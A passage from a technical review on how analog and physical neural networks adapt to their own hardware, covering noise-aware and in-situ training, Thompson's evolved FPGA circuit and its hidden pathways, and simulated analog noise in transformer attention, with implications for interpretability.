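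Retraining restored about half of the performance the models had lost to noise. The smaller model, Llama, still did poorly on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 45.8% to 22.6% under noise, and retraining raised it only to 30.8%.

Quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training, did poorly by comparison. Büchel and colleagues think that such models overfit to the fixed rounding errors, much as a network on device A can overfit to A's deviations. Analog noise then pushes the weights to values between the rounding levels, which did not occur in training. But Büchel and colleagues also say the method gives some protection, and the Llama model trained this way did outperform the original under noise.

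The reverse transfer works better. When Büchel and colleagues rounded their analog models to 4 bits without further training, Phi-3-mini scored 66.6% and Llama 41.9%, slightly above the models trained for 4 bits. The analog models also kept their lead over the quantization-aware ones when the simulated noise was 1.5 or 2 times as strong. A device-tolerant network should behave this way, because its training did not fit it to one set of errors. However, all of this evidence comes from simulation. Tests of similar training on actual AIMC chips cover image and speech networks with fewer than 50 million parameters.

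### Training with the device in the loop

When engineers lack an accurate software model of the hardware, they can run the inputs through the device itself and measure the output. They still need to know how each setting affects that output, and changing thousands of settings one at a time is slow.

In physics-aware training, the method behind Wright and Onodera's optical, mechanical and electrical networks, the device performs the forward pass and a digital model estimates the gradient for the backward pass. The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* explains that the digital model does not have to be exact, as long as its gradient points in roughly the right direction.

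This also explains how the device's deviations get into the weights. Suppose the device outputs y = (w + δ_A)x, while the digital model contains no deviation at all and predicts y = wx. With target t = w\*x and a step size μ, the update is

w ← w − 2μ(y − t)x

The last x is the digital model's estimate of how y depends on w. But y is the measured output, so the updates stop only when the device's output is correct, at w = w\* − δ_A. The weight then includes a correction for the device's fault, which nobody measured or modelled.

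In-situ training does not always fit a network so narrowly to one chip. Dynamic noise during the measurements has the same flattening effect as injected noise. Training also introduces a new programming error each time it rewrites a memory cell, so the network adapts to a changing set of errors. This may be why the memristor networks described earlier kept their accuracy when researchers moved them to a second chip.

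Hardware can also interfere with learning. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, built a network of transistors that act as adjustable resistors and set their own resistance without a computer. The network has two copies, one that receives only the inputs and another whose output the experimenters nudge towards the right answer. Each resistor then adjusts according to the difference between the squared voltages across it in the two copies. When the answer is right, this difference should be zero and learning should stop.

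In practice it does not quite stop. The components that measure and apply the adjustments have small fixed errors, so the resistors keep moving. Near a solution G\*, the settings G follow

dG/dt = −M(G − G\*) + B

where M describes the curvature around the solution and B is the fixed bias of the components. In steep directions, learning pushes back and the settings stop close to the solution. In flat directions nothing opposes the bias, and the settings drift until they reach the limit of the hardware.

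Dillavou and colleagues observed this by alternately training the network on two tasks. Its settings kept moving in a loop, whereas a perfect network would find settings that solve both tasks and stay there. When each turn was long, the network lost the ability to do one task while learning the other. A smaller version with two adjustable resistors followed the same loop from every starting point, even from settings that solved both tasks, which rules out random noise as the cause. A modified training procedure greatly reduced the drift without any digital model.

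Flatness therefore makes a network's settings harder to interpret. It protects the outputs from errors in the settings, but it also allows the settings to drift. A researcher who compares the recorded settings of two such networks, or of one network on two days, may find large differences that have no effect on the trained task.

### Training that transfers between devices

A 2024 method looked for flat minima deliberately. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* describes a two-step update for the settings θ:

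1. Compute the gradient g and move a short distance r uphill, to θ′ = θ + r · g/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ′, return to θ, and update θ with this second gradient.

The first step of the sharpness-aware method finds roughly the worst point nearby, and the second lowers the loss there. Injecting noise instead lowers the average loss over random directions. The sharpness-aware method penalizes the steepest direction more strongly, but it needs two gradient calculations per update.

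The tests on real hardware examined how well networks tolerate changing conditions. One used a silicon chip with microring resonators, tiny loops of waveguide that pass more or less light depending on their temperature. The researchers measured one ring and assumed that the others were identical, though they differed. A network with ordinary training was expected to recognise 98% of handwritten digits but recognised 80% on the chip. A network with sharpness-aware training recognised 97% on the chip. As the chip's temperature varied between 21 and 23 °C, the ordinary network's accuracy fell as low as 7%, while the sharpness-aware network stayed accurate. The largest curvature of the loss was 746.8 for the ordinary network and 1.17 for the sharpness-aware one.

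The transfer between devices took place only in simulation. The simulated network processed images digitally and then sent them through a 64 × 64 mesh of interferometers, which are optical elements that split and recombine light. Each device had a different set of manufacturing errors.

- Ordinary training in software gave 69.1% on a device with errors.
- Physics-aware training with the device in the loop did no better, at 67.7%, because the digital model's gradients were too far off.
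- An improved in-situ method with extra networks to predict the device's errors reached 92.3%, but fell to 58.6% on other devices.
- Physics-aware training with the sharpness-aware update reached 96.1%, and still had 95.2% after the move.

The improved method had found a solution with nearly twice the maximum curvature of ordinary software training, 246 against 130. According to the formula, such a narrow minimum is a risk. With the sharpness-aware update, the maximum curvature was 0.39. Both networks trained with a device in the loop, so the loop alone did not make a network device-specific. However, the task was easy, and digital layers did part of the computation. Nobody has shown the same contrast between two physical copies of a large network.

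The evidence for transfer between physical devices is stronger in reservoir computing, where engineers train only the readout. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, used memristors, which are resistors whose response depends on earlier inputs. To make a readout transfer between devices, they recorded the responses of several devices, joined the recordings end to end and fitted one readout to all of them.

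In a spoken-digit test, readouts fitted to one set of three titanium oxide memristors and moved to another set scored 28.2%, 67.8% or 81.8%, depending on the training set. A readout fitted to all three training sets scored 92.4%. This somewhat overstates the transfer, because two of the three memristors in the test set had also been in one of the training sets, in the same positions. The test with niobium oxide memristors is more convincing. It used one device at a time, and the transferred readout scored 13.8% after training on a single device and 89.4% after training on several. A readout trained on the test device itself scored 88%, so in this case training on several devices did not reduce accuracy.

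These gains are much larger than the step from 2σ² to 1.33σ² in the single-weight example, probably because a readout can choose among many signals. Fitting it to data from several devices can give more weight to signals that mean the same thing on all of them and less to the peculiarities of one. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method worked best when the new device fell within the range of variation in the training set, so a badly atypical chip would still be a problem.

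The electrode experiment in *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection*, where training favoured different connections on devices A and B, also shows how strong these preferences were. Each device had seven electrodes for inputs and controls, allowing 210 distinct ways to connect four signals. The researchers trained 250 networks for each combination of device and task, using software models calibrated on the real devices. If the choice of electrodes made no difference, each arrangement would have appeared in about 0.5% of the networks. On device A, the five most common arrangements accounted for 38% of the networks on one task and 50% on the other. On device B, the figures were 40% and 22%.

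Even so, at least half of the networks on each device used some other arrangement. A device makes certain solutions more likely but does not determine which one a network learns, and the experiment did not test whether the arrangements favoured on A would fail on B. Different settings on two devices are therefore weak evidence that either network is device-specific. An analyst would first have to know how much the settings vary between training runs on the same device.

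### Where large models are heading

Recent work on large models mostly tries to avoid dependence on a device. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, leave the trained model as it is and change only how the chip represents it. For a layer with weights W and input x, they use the identity

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ) R_in(x − μ) + Wμ

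Here μ is the average input, and R_in and R_out are rotations that spread a large value evenly over many channels. The array stores the matrix in the first bracket, and digital circuits compute the rest. On perfect hardware the result would be exactly Wx. The rotated matrix has fewer extreme weights, so the same conductance error does less damage on a noisy array. Like clipping, this reduces σ without changing the curvature.

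In simulations of resistive memory with 6-bit output converters, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 74.4% in ordinary arithmetic, 27.0% on the unmodified array and 72.2% with the rotations. Karfakis and Gupta also repeated the test of Büchel and colleagues on four of the benchmarks. Phi-3-mini scored 72.9% without changes, 78.4% with the rotations and 79.7% after full retraining. Llama-3.2-1B showed a wider gap between the two methods, scoring 42.8% with the rotations and 45.5% after full retraining. The rotation method fixes all its settings in advance, without measuring the chip, so the result is device-tolerant. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, which weakens the case for tuning them to each chip.

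Low-rank adapters could make a network depend more on its hardware. An adapter corrects a frozen weight matrix by adding the product of two narrow trainable matrices, as in the calibration of Dong and colleagues. If the narrow matrices are 8 numbers wide, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of its size. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) simulates adapters that both run and train on analog arrays. A cell's conductance can change only in fixed steps, so smaller updates accumulate in digital memory until they add up to a whole step. The method also keeps unusually large inputs from swamping the rest, which raised Llama-3-8B's score on a question-answering test with input noise from 24.5% to 43.6%, compared with 47.8% without the noise.

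If each chip trained its own adapters on top of the same base model, the result would be device-calibrated. Li and colleagues do not test whether adapters transfer between chips. Their simulated input noise changes at every multiplication, so an adapter cannot memorise it, but a real chip would also have static deviations. The adapters learn the new task while compensating for the hardware, whereas the calibration of Dong and colleagues only matches each layer to its digital version. An analyst looking for what fine-tuning taught such a model would find it mixed with corrections for the chip.

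*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a trained model permanently into hardware, with a new version about once a year. The HC1 chip from the startup Taalas is an existing digital example. It has Llama 3.1 8B wired into it and runs about ten times faster than a GPU on about a tenth of the power. The model is device-tolerant because digital copies of the chip compute the same thing.

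The analog version is hypothetical. Wright and colleagues estimate, in what they describe as back-of-the-envelope figures, that a trillion parameters would fit into a thread of patterned glass a millimetre wide and a metre long, and that one pass through it would use about 100 microjoules, against roughly 1 joule on GPUs. No two pieces of glass would be identical, and nobody could rewrite the parameters once the glass was made. Wright and colleagues suggest that programmable circuits around the glass could compensate for differences from the intended model, which would make the system device-calibrated. The design would still have to tolerate most manufacturing errors, because a small programmable part could not correct a trillion parameters one by one.

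Training once for all chips is usually more economical than training for each chip. Retraining Phi-3-mini took Büchel and colleagues about 230 hours on 96 GPUs, or some 22,000 GPU-hours. The result can be used on any number of chips, whereas repeating the training for each of 10,000 chips would take 220 million GPU-hours. Training on the chips themselves might be cheaper, but each chip would need the data and the circuits for learning. A model tuned to one chip would also fit it less well as the cells drifted, and would have to be tuned again if the chip were replaced.

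The possible gain is small by comparison. Weight noise lowers the retrained models' scores by only about 2 points, so even a perfect correction for one chip's programming errors could recover no more than that. A small set of corrections might provide most of that gain without retraining the whole model.

The efficiency case for tuning is stronger where hardware is hard to make precise. Büchel and colleagues note that the power and chip area needed for analog computation grow exponentially with precision. A network that can adapt to its own device could use cheaper, less accurate parts. This is Hinton's original argument for mortal computation, and it is most persuasive for small systems whose physics nobody can model well. But programmable analog hardware is still far from the scale of a large language model. According to Wright and colleagues, the largest chips hold fewer than 100 million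 parameters.

A large model that works on only one chip therefore looks unlikely with the designs now under study. The most probable outcome is models that tolerate differences between devices, with small corrections for each chip where the hardware is less precise. Models would most likely become more chip-specific by learning after deployment. Li and colleagues have on-device use in mind. If a phone or robot kept training its adapters for years, it would still share its base model with every other unit, but its adapters would fit its own chip more and more closely.

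## Reverse-engineering a circuit that relied on one chip

Nobody has yet explained, part by part, a neural network that had adapted closely to its own chip. The nearest precedent is a small electronic circuit produced by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. He used a search program that tested candidate circuits on real hardware. The resulting circuit did its task almost perfectly, but it depended on physical effects that its configuration file did not show. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the experiment and the first tests of which parts mattered. He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to work out the mechanism.

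### A tone detector without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells in which stored bits set what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell took 18 bits to specify, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

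The search program was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen mainly for their high scores, with sections swapped between some pairs and an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string. The score was

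F = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz tones) |

where iₜ is the output voltage added up over tone t. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero, because such circuits had otherwise gained a slight advantage from measurement effects and the search never got past them.

The score depended only on the voltage at one pin of one chip, so the search kept any physical effect that moved this voltage in the right direction. In the last section's terms, the search minimised the loss on device A alone.

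The best circuit of the first generation gave a constant 5 volts for both tones. By generation 220 the best one copied its input, and by generation 2,800 it separated the tones with some glitches. The last visible faults disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000, after two to three weeks. Some of the intermediate waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly and normally settles at one of two extreme voltages. These circuits had no clock, so their gates could affect one another before they had settled.

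### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find the working parts, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded every part that had no path to the output. He deliberately erred on the side of keeping parts, assuming that every input to a cell could affect that cell's output. About half of the circuit remained.

The next test was a form of ablation. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again. It removed the clamp if the score fell and left it in place otherwise, then moved on to another cell. At the end, 32 cells remained unclamped because clamping any of them lowered the score.

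Tracing had eliminated some of those 32 cells because no path of wires connected them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that these cells, which he shaded grey in the diagram, influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Some grey cells were more important than others. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, either stray pulses in the output or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbour used the result of its logic function. Two active connections passed through that cell, so it was physically close to important signals.

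The automatic search also made mistakes. Clamping a single cell in the top-left corner lowered the score by less than the measurement noise, so the program accepted the clamp and moved on to the next cell. By the time it had clamped all such cells, the damage was obvious. Thompson had to intervene and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes. The same thing can happen in any study that removes components one after another. If ten components each contribute 0.3 points and the noise hides any change below 0.5, no individual test will detect a change, but removing all ten will lower the score by 3 points.

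Hidden pathways can extend outside the chip. In another Sussex experiment, an evolved circuit that was supposed to oscillate instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) covers the experiment, and Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* gives the researchers' own account. Ablating parts of such a circuit could show which parts receive the signal, but not where it comes from.

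### Moving and heating the circuit

Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7% of its score, which measures a difference in voltage, not the share of tones it got right. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region lost some of its score, and a different one worked perfectly.

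The repair took 100 generations, compared with about 4,100 for the original search, so most of the solution probably survived the move. That makes the circuit closer to a device-calibrated network than to a device-specific one. Thompson and Layzell later found that performance also degraded on another chip of the same type, but did not report by how much.

An evolved circuit transferred even less well in a newer experiment, reported in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). The researchers first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model, and its frequency varied by about 6%, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. This was a single circuit, and it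 was unsteady even on the chip it evolved on, so the result is weak evidence of how often evolved circuits fail when moved. It does show that a small difference between chips can drastically affect a circuit that nobody designed to tolerate it.

Temperature had a more gradual effect on Thompson's circuit. At 31 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz, with a mixture in between, so both test tones were far from the boundary. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the boundary shifted and brief wrong pulses appeared for one tone or the other. The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved. A conventional digital circuit would have behaved the same at all these temperatures.

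As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is similar to the training on several devices described earlier. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues later evolved analog control circuits that worked in several areas of one chip (*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*).

### What the later analysis found

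Thompson initially guessed that the feedback loops delayed the signal and mixed it with the original (Davidson, 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*, *New Scientist*). This was hard to check because the FPGA gave only digital access to its cells.

Thompson and Layzell combined several indirect methods. They drew the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram, temporarily assuming that each cell behaved as a proper gate, and divided the diagram into parts A, B and C. They also varied the input, connected internal signals to the chip's pins, monitored the chip's power consumption, simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from other components, and examined its ancestors.

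They found that the circuit does not measure frequency as such. It measures the length of each high pulse, which is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone. A single pulse is enough, and the low stretch between pulses can be as short as 200 nanoseconds. The search had used only regular square waves, in which pulse length and frequency always change together, so the score could not have favoured one over the other. Each pulse has the following effect:

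1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the feedback loops in parts A and B stop. They contain gates such as AND and OR, where one input can fix the result whatever the other input does.
2. The input stays high. Part C, a loop built around a switch called a multiplexer, holds the output at its previous value. Nothing else in the circuit appears to change.
3. The input goes low. Part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse was.
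4. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation to set the output. The output is steady and correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and part C then holds it.

The second step is puzzling because, if the circuit is static during the pulse, something in it must still record how much time has passed. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity during the pulse. Power consumption fell to its resting level. They observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working, and none of the signals changed. They also made a detector out of two cells to catch any very short spikes circulating unseen, and it registered nothing.

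They then tried to reproduce the behaviour in a detailed simulation, using many different time delays and stray capacitances, but it never distinguished the pulses. Neither did a copy built from separate multiplexer chips, even though it matched the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them. Both did go quiet during the pulse, as the original circuit had.

Another clue came from the evolutionary record. In the first ancestor that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that it did not use.

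Thompson and Layzell explained in detail how parts B and C turn part A's oscillation into a steady output, and they reproduced this stage in simulation. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were critical. This also accounted for the grey cells, which all lie on or next to these signals' paths. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

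The researchers never identified the timing mechanism, the physical quantity that changes during the pulse and sets part A's starting state. They ruled out circulating signals, self-heating, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between its two states. Their best guess was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges.

### An assurance without a full explanation

Despite this gap, they drew a conclusion about reliability. Even a simple system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behaviour without an outside cause. Each candidate's test lasted only five seconds, so a circuit with this fault could have earned a perfect score.

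Thompson and Layzell argued that such a failure was very unlikely here, because every high pulse forces the feedback loops into the same fixed logic state. With the tones in the experiment, that happens 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, so an irregularity in the oscillations cannot build up over hours if the next pulse removes it. The argument relies only on the logic diagram and the evidence that the oscillations stop, so it doesn't require identifying the unknown mechanism.

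The assurance applies only as long as pulses keep arriving, because no reset takes place while the input stays low. The reset also cannot erase everything, because the circuit must still respond to the length of the pulse that has just ended. If the unidentified quantity also changed slowly over weeks, the argument would not rule out a gradual failure. Thompson and Layzell treated temperature, noise and ageing as a separate problem.

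### Errors in the popular versions

The circuit became well known through retellings that made it seem more mysterious than it was. Davidson's article described 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no connection to the output, and reported that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected those five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) put the total at 37 and added that disabling any one of the five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart. People still repeat the figure of 37 online, for example in a forum comment by rkagerer.

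Thompson's paper gives the circuit's size as 32 cells and includes the grey cells in its drawing of the working circuit, so they should count among the 32, as they did in a short notice in Science Frontiers (1998). The figure of 37 probably comes from counting the grey cells twice. The claim about disabling any one of them is also wrong, because only the bottom-right cell had a severe effect on its own. The others are better described as fine-tuning the circuit than as essential to it.

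Damn Interesting also names magnetic flux as the likely cause. Thompson had mentioned electromagnetic coupling as one of two possibilities, and the later work traced the grey cells' influence to signal delays but did not establish which physical effect changes those delays. By 2007, researchers had some idea of how the circuit worked.

### The six assumptions, applied to this circuit

The circuit gives the clearest evidence about one of the six assumptions behind interpretability methods, that the recorded connections are the ones the system uses. Thompson's configuration file was correct in every bit but left out influences that affected the output. Only a comparison of two methods exposed them. Tracing showed which cells could affect the output through wires, and clamping showed which cells affected it by any route. Researchers could make the same comparison on a physical neural network.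 If ablating a component changes the output but the component has no recorded path to it, that is evidence of a hidden pathway. Agreement between the two methods would be weaker evidence that no hidden pathway exists, because an unrecorded influence could also run between connected components.

The assumption that researchers can alter internal states held only in part. Researchers could identify the grey cells by clamping them, but clamping also changed the delays on nearby connections. From the clamping results alone, they might have concluded that the grey cells carried information about the tone. Voltage drop on an analog in-memory chip creates a similar risk of misinterpretation.

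Reading the states was harder, because connecting an internal signal to a pin sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working. Even a probe trained on perfect readings of the logic signals could not have recovered how long the pulse had lasted, because all of those signals were constant during the pulse. Yet the circuit was storing that information. On analog hardware, a probe's failure to find some information is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks it.

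Repeated runs gave the same results as long as the temperature stayed within the range of the original search. Noise was a problem mainly for the smallest effects, where the automatic clamping test went wrong.

The remaining two assumptions are that features keep their meaning across copies and that circuits found in one copy apply to the others. Part A's two kinds of oscillation are the closest thing here to features, since they stand for a long or a short pulse. Nobody repeated the analysis in another region or on another chip, but the circuit lost little performance when it was moved, which suggests that the mechanism was still there. The mechanism was missing from the simulation and the rebuilt version, even though the logic was the same. The basic mechanism seems to have depended on this type of chip, while only the fine-tuning depended on the particular piece of silicon. An explanation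 of a physical neural network might likewise hold for every chip of one design but fail for the software model that researchers find easiest to study.

### Where the comparison with neural networks is weak

Thompson's circuit had 32 working cells and one yes-or-no task, whereas a language model has billions of weights and many overlapping abilities. Two specialists with full control of the hardware could not completely explain those 32 cells, which is discouraging for work on much larger systems. But size can also help, because each output of a large network usually depends on many small contributions, so a stray coupling between two components would often have little effect on its own.

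The search method matters more. A genetic algorithm keeps any random change that improves the measured output, whatever the reason. Backpropagation has no gradient for a pathway that its model of the computation leaves out. When the device is part of the training loop, backpropagation can compensate for such a pathway, as it does for other fixed errors, but it is unlikely to build a new mechanism out of one. Methods that change a setting on the device and measure whether the output improves don't have this limit, so Thompson's result is a better guide to them than to backpropagation.

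The circuit also connected digital cells in feedback loops with no clock, a use their designers had ruled out, and a few nanoseconds of delay could decide the result. The analog in-memory chips proposed for language models convert the output of each grid to digital form, which keeps small timing differences from passing to the next layer. Self-adjusting resistor networks and nanowire networks have nothing between their parts to block such differences. Like Thompson's circuit, a nanowire network can also hold information about past inputs that does not show up in its present voltages.

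## What analog noise does to attention and activations in transformers

Few laboratories have analog hardware large enough to run a transformer, so most evidence about noise inside these models comes from simulation. *Attention Under Attack* (Rahman and Qian, 2026) is the most detailed study of how noise affects attention.

An attention head multiplies each token's activation by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head sums the values, weighted by these numbers. The result goes through an output projection, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

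### Test scores under simulated noise

Rahman and Qian tested five pretrained models that read a whole text at once: BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used IBM's simulator to place every linear layer on phase-change memory tiles and kept softmax and normalisation digital. Weight noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum conductance. The simulation also included read noise of 0.0175, output noise of 0.04, converter rounding and drift. None of the models had been trained with noise, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

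Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points when the models classified the sentiment of a sentence or judged whether one sentence implies another. Some models lost more on SQuAD, which asks for the exact span of a passage that answers a question. RoBERTa's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 95 to 89, DeBERTa's from 95 to 92, and BERT's from 89 to 88.

Accuracy can understate the damage. DeBERTa's accuracy on the implication task fell by only 2 points, but its loss rose from 0.48 to 1.40, so it must have given some correct answers much lower probabilities than before.

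Rahman and Qian also tested two text-generating models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns give the change in accuracy in points.

| Noise | Weight noise | Output noise | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.025 | 0.02 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.04 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.08 | −7.1 | −6.4 |

Multiple-choice questions probably understate the harm from analog noise, because the model never has to build on its own output. In a long answer, one wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare hardware measurement of this, using a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips for the linear multiplications and digital processors for the rest. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B, which fills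 in a masked text over many rounds and can leave uncertain tokens until later, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%.

Those two models were also trained differently, so the comparison alone does not isolate the cause. But when Feng, Ye and colleagues forced a small model of the second type to commit to a token in the first round instead of the ninth, the mismatch in the text that followed rose from 0.265 to 0.835.

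### Making one component noisy at a time

To find the noise-sensitive parts, Rahman and Qian converted a whole model to analog form, then replaced all layers except those of the type under test with noise-free versions. Any remaining loss of accuracy must come from that type. The method resembles ablation, but it disturbs a component without disabling it.

Noise in the query, key and value projections caused the largest losses in all the models, followed by noise in the attention output projection. The feed-forward layers were the most robust. Rahman and Qian conclude that noise mainly disrupts where a model attends, and has less effect on how it transforms the information it attends to. The result for the value projection does not fit this conclusion well, because within a layer only queries and keys determine the attention weights, while values carry the content that the head moves. If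 noisy values do as much harm as noisy queries, part of the damage is to the content.

Other studies rank the components differently:

- Lammie (2026), in *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, made one weight matrix of GPT-2 noisy at a time and found only moderate sensitivity in the combined query, key and value projections. A few matrices in the first three blocks mattered far more.
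- Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, studied rounding in the output converters of a simulated chip running LLaMA-2-7B. The value, attention output and final feed-forward projections needed most of the high-resolution converters, and queries and keys needed few.
- *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) examines models that send each token to a few of many feed-forward "experts". In OLMoE, programming noise in the attention layers, which hold 3.88% of the parameters, cost more accuracy than noise in experts holding 81.5%.

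Some of the disagreement comes from the type of noise, since a rounding error at the output of a column behaves differently from an error in a stored weight. The unit of comparison also matters. Rahman and Qian made a projection noisy in every layer at once, so their test can't isolate a single fragile matrix like the one Lammie found. In OLMoE, every token passes through attention but only some reach a given expert, so usage explains part of the gap. All four studies find sensitive components somewhere in the attention path, but they don't support a general rule that queries and keys are the weak point.

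The expert study also found that experts with large weights are the most sensitive to programming noise, and proved in a simplified model that these are the experts that specialise in frequent tokens. If this holds in full-size models, the components that handle the most common patterns would receive some of the largest absolute errors.

### How the attention weights change

Rahman and Qian compared each head's attention weights in the digital model, A, with those in the noisy model, A′, using two measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

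KL(A‖A′) = Σᵢ Aᵢ log(Aᵢ/A′ᵢ)

It is zero when the weights are identical and grows as they move apart. The entropy shift is

ΔH = H(A′) − H(A), where H(A) = −Σᵢ Aᵢ log Aᵢ

A positive shift means that the head spreads its attention over more tokens.

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If noise changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy rises by 0.23 and the divergence is 0.09. If noise instead swaps the first two weights, the entropy does not change, but the divergence is 0.63. The swap is worse for anyone relying on a circuit diagram, because the head now reads mainly from a different token.

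When RoBERTa answered questions, divergence increased from layer to layer. A small group of heads accounted for much of it, while many others stayed fairly stable. More heads gained entropy than lost it, so attention generally became more diffuse.

*Selective KV Cache Protection* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how noise in the stored keys flattens attention. Language models often direct attention to the first token, known as an attention sink, when nothing else is relevant. Noise reduces the contrast between scores, so attention spreads more evenly across tokens and the sink receives less of it. In one example from Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity between the noisy and clean attention maps was 0.52, where 1 means the maps match up to scale. Keeping the first and most recent tokens in digital memory raised it to 0.93.

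The noise model came from measurements on hundreds of chips, but the language models ran in simulation. The experiment also stored keys and values in analog memory, which many designs avoid. Even so, it shows that a head with a flatter attention map may still be able to find the relevant word. The map may be flatter only because no token is available to absorb the head's spare attention.

Neither measure separates static deviations from dynamic noise. A head that always shifts the same way on one chip needs a new description for that chip, whereas a head that varies around its original pattern may only need averaging. Three seeds are also a small sample for estimating how much heads would differ between chips.

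### Accumulated error or fragile layers

Rahman and Qian suggest that divergence grows with depth because higher-level semantic reasoning is more sensitive to noise. But every layer in their analog model was noisy, so the late layers also received the errors of all the earlier ones.

A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Let δᵢ be the error in the score for token i. The noisy weights are then proportional to Aᵢ·exp(δᵢ), and for small errors

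KL(A‖A′) ≈ ½ · Var_A(δ)

where Var_A is the variance of the score errors across tokens, weighted by attention. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. If every block adds an independent error of the same size, the error variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, and so does the divergence. It would be about 12 times higher at block 12 than at block 1 even if all the blocks were equally sensitive. Real blocks also rescale and transform the errors they receive, so this is only a baseline.

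Lammie's experiment added noise to only one of GPT-2's 49 weight matrices at a time, so the matrix being tested inherited no noise from the others. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Noise in the first block's attention output raised perplexity by 33.1, compared with 7.3 for the same matrix in the last block and less than 0.22 in most of the middle blocks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers are the most fragile. However, early errors pass through more layers, so the figures combine a matrix's sensitivity to noise with how far its errors can spread.

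Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, derived that accumulated noise in fully connected analog networks generally levels off with depth. In the vision transformers of Yao and colleagues, divergence stayed low through the first eight blocks and rose sharply in the last four. They attribute this pattern to errors that grow from layer to layer, but more sensitive heads in the late blocks could produce the same curve.

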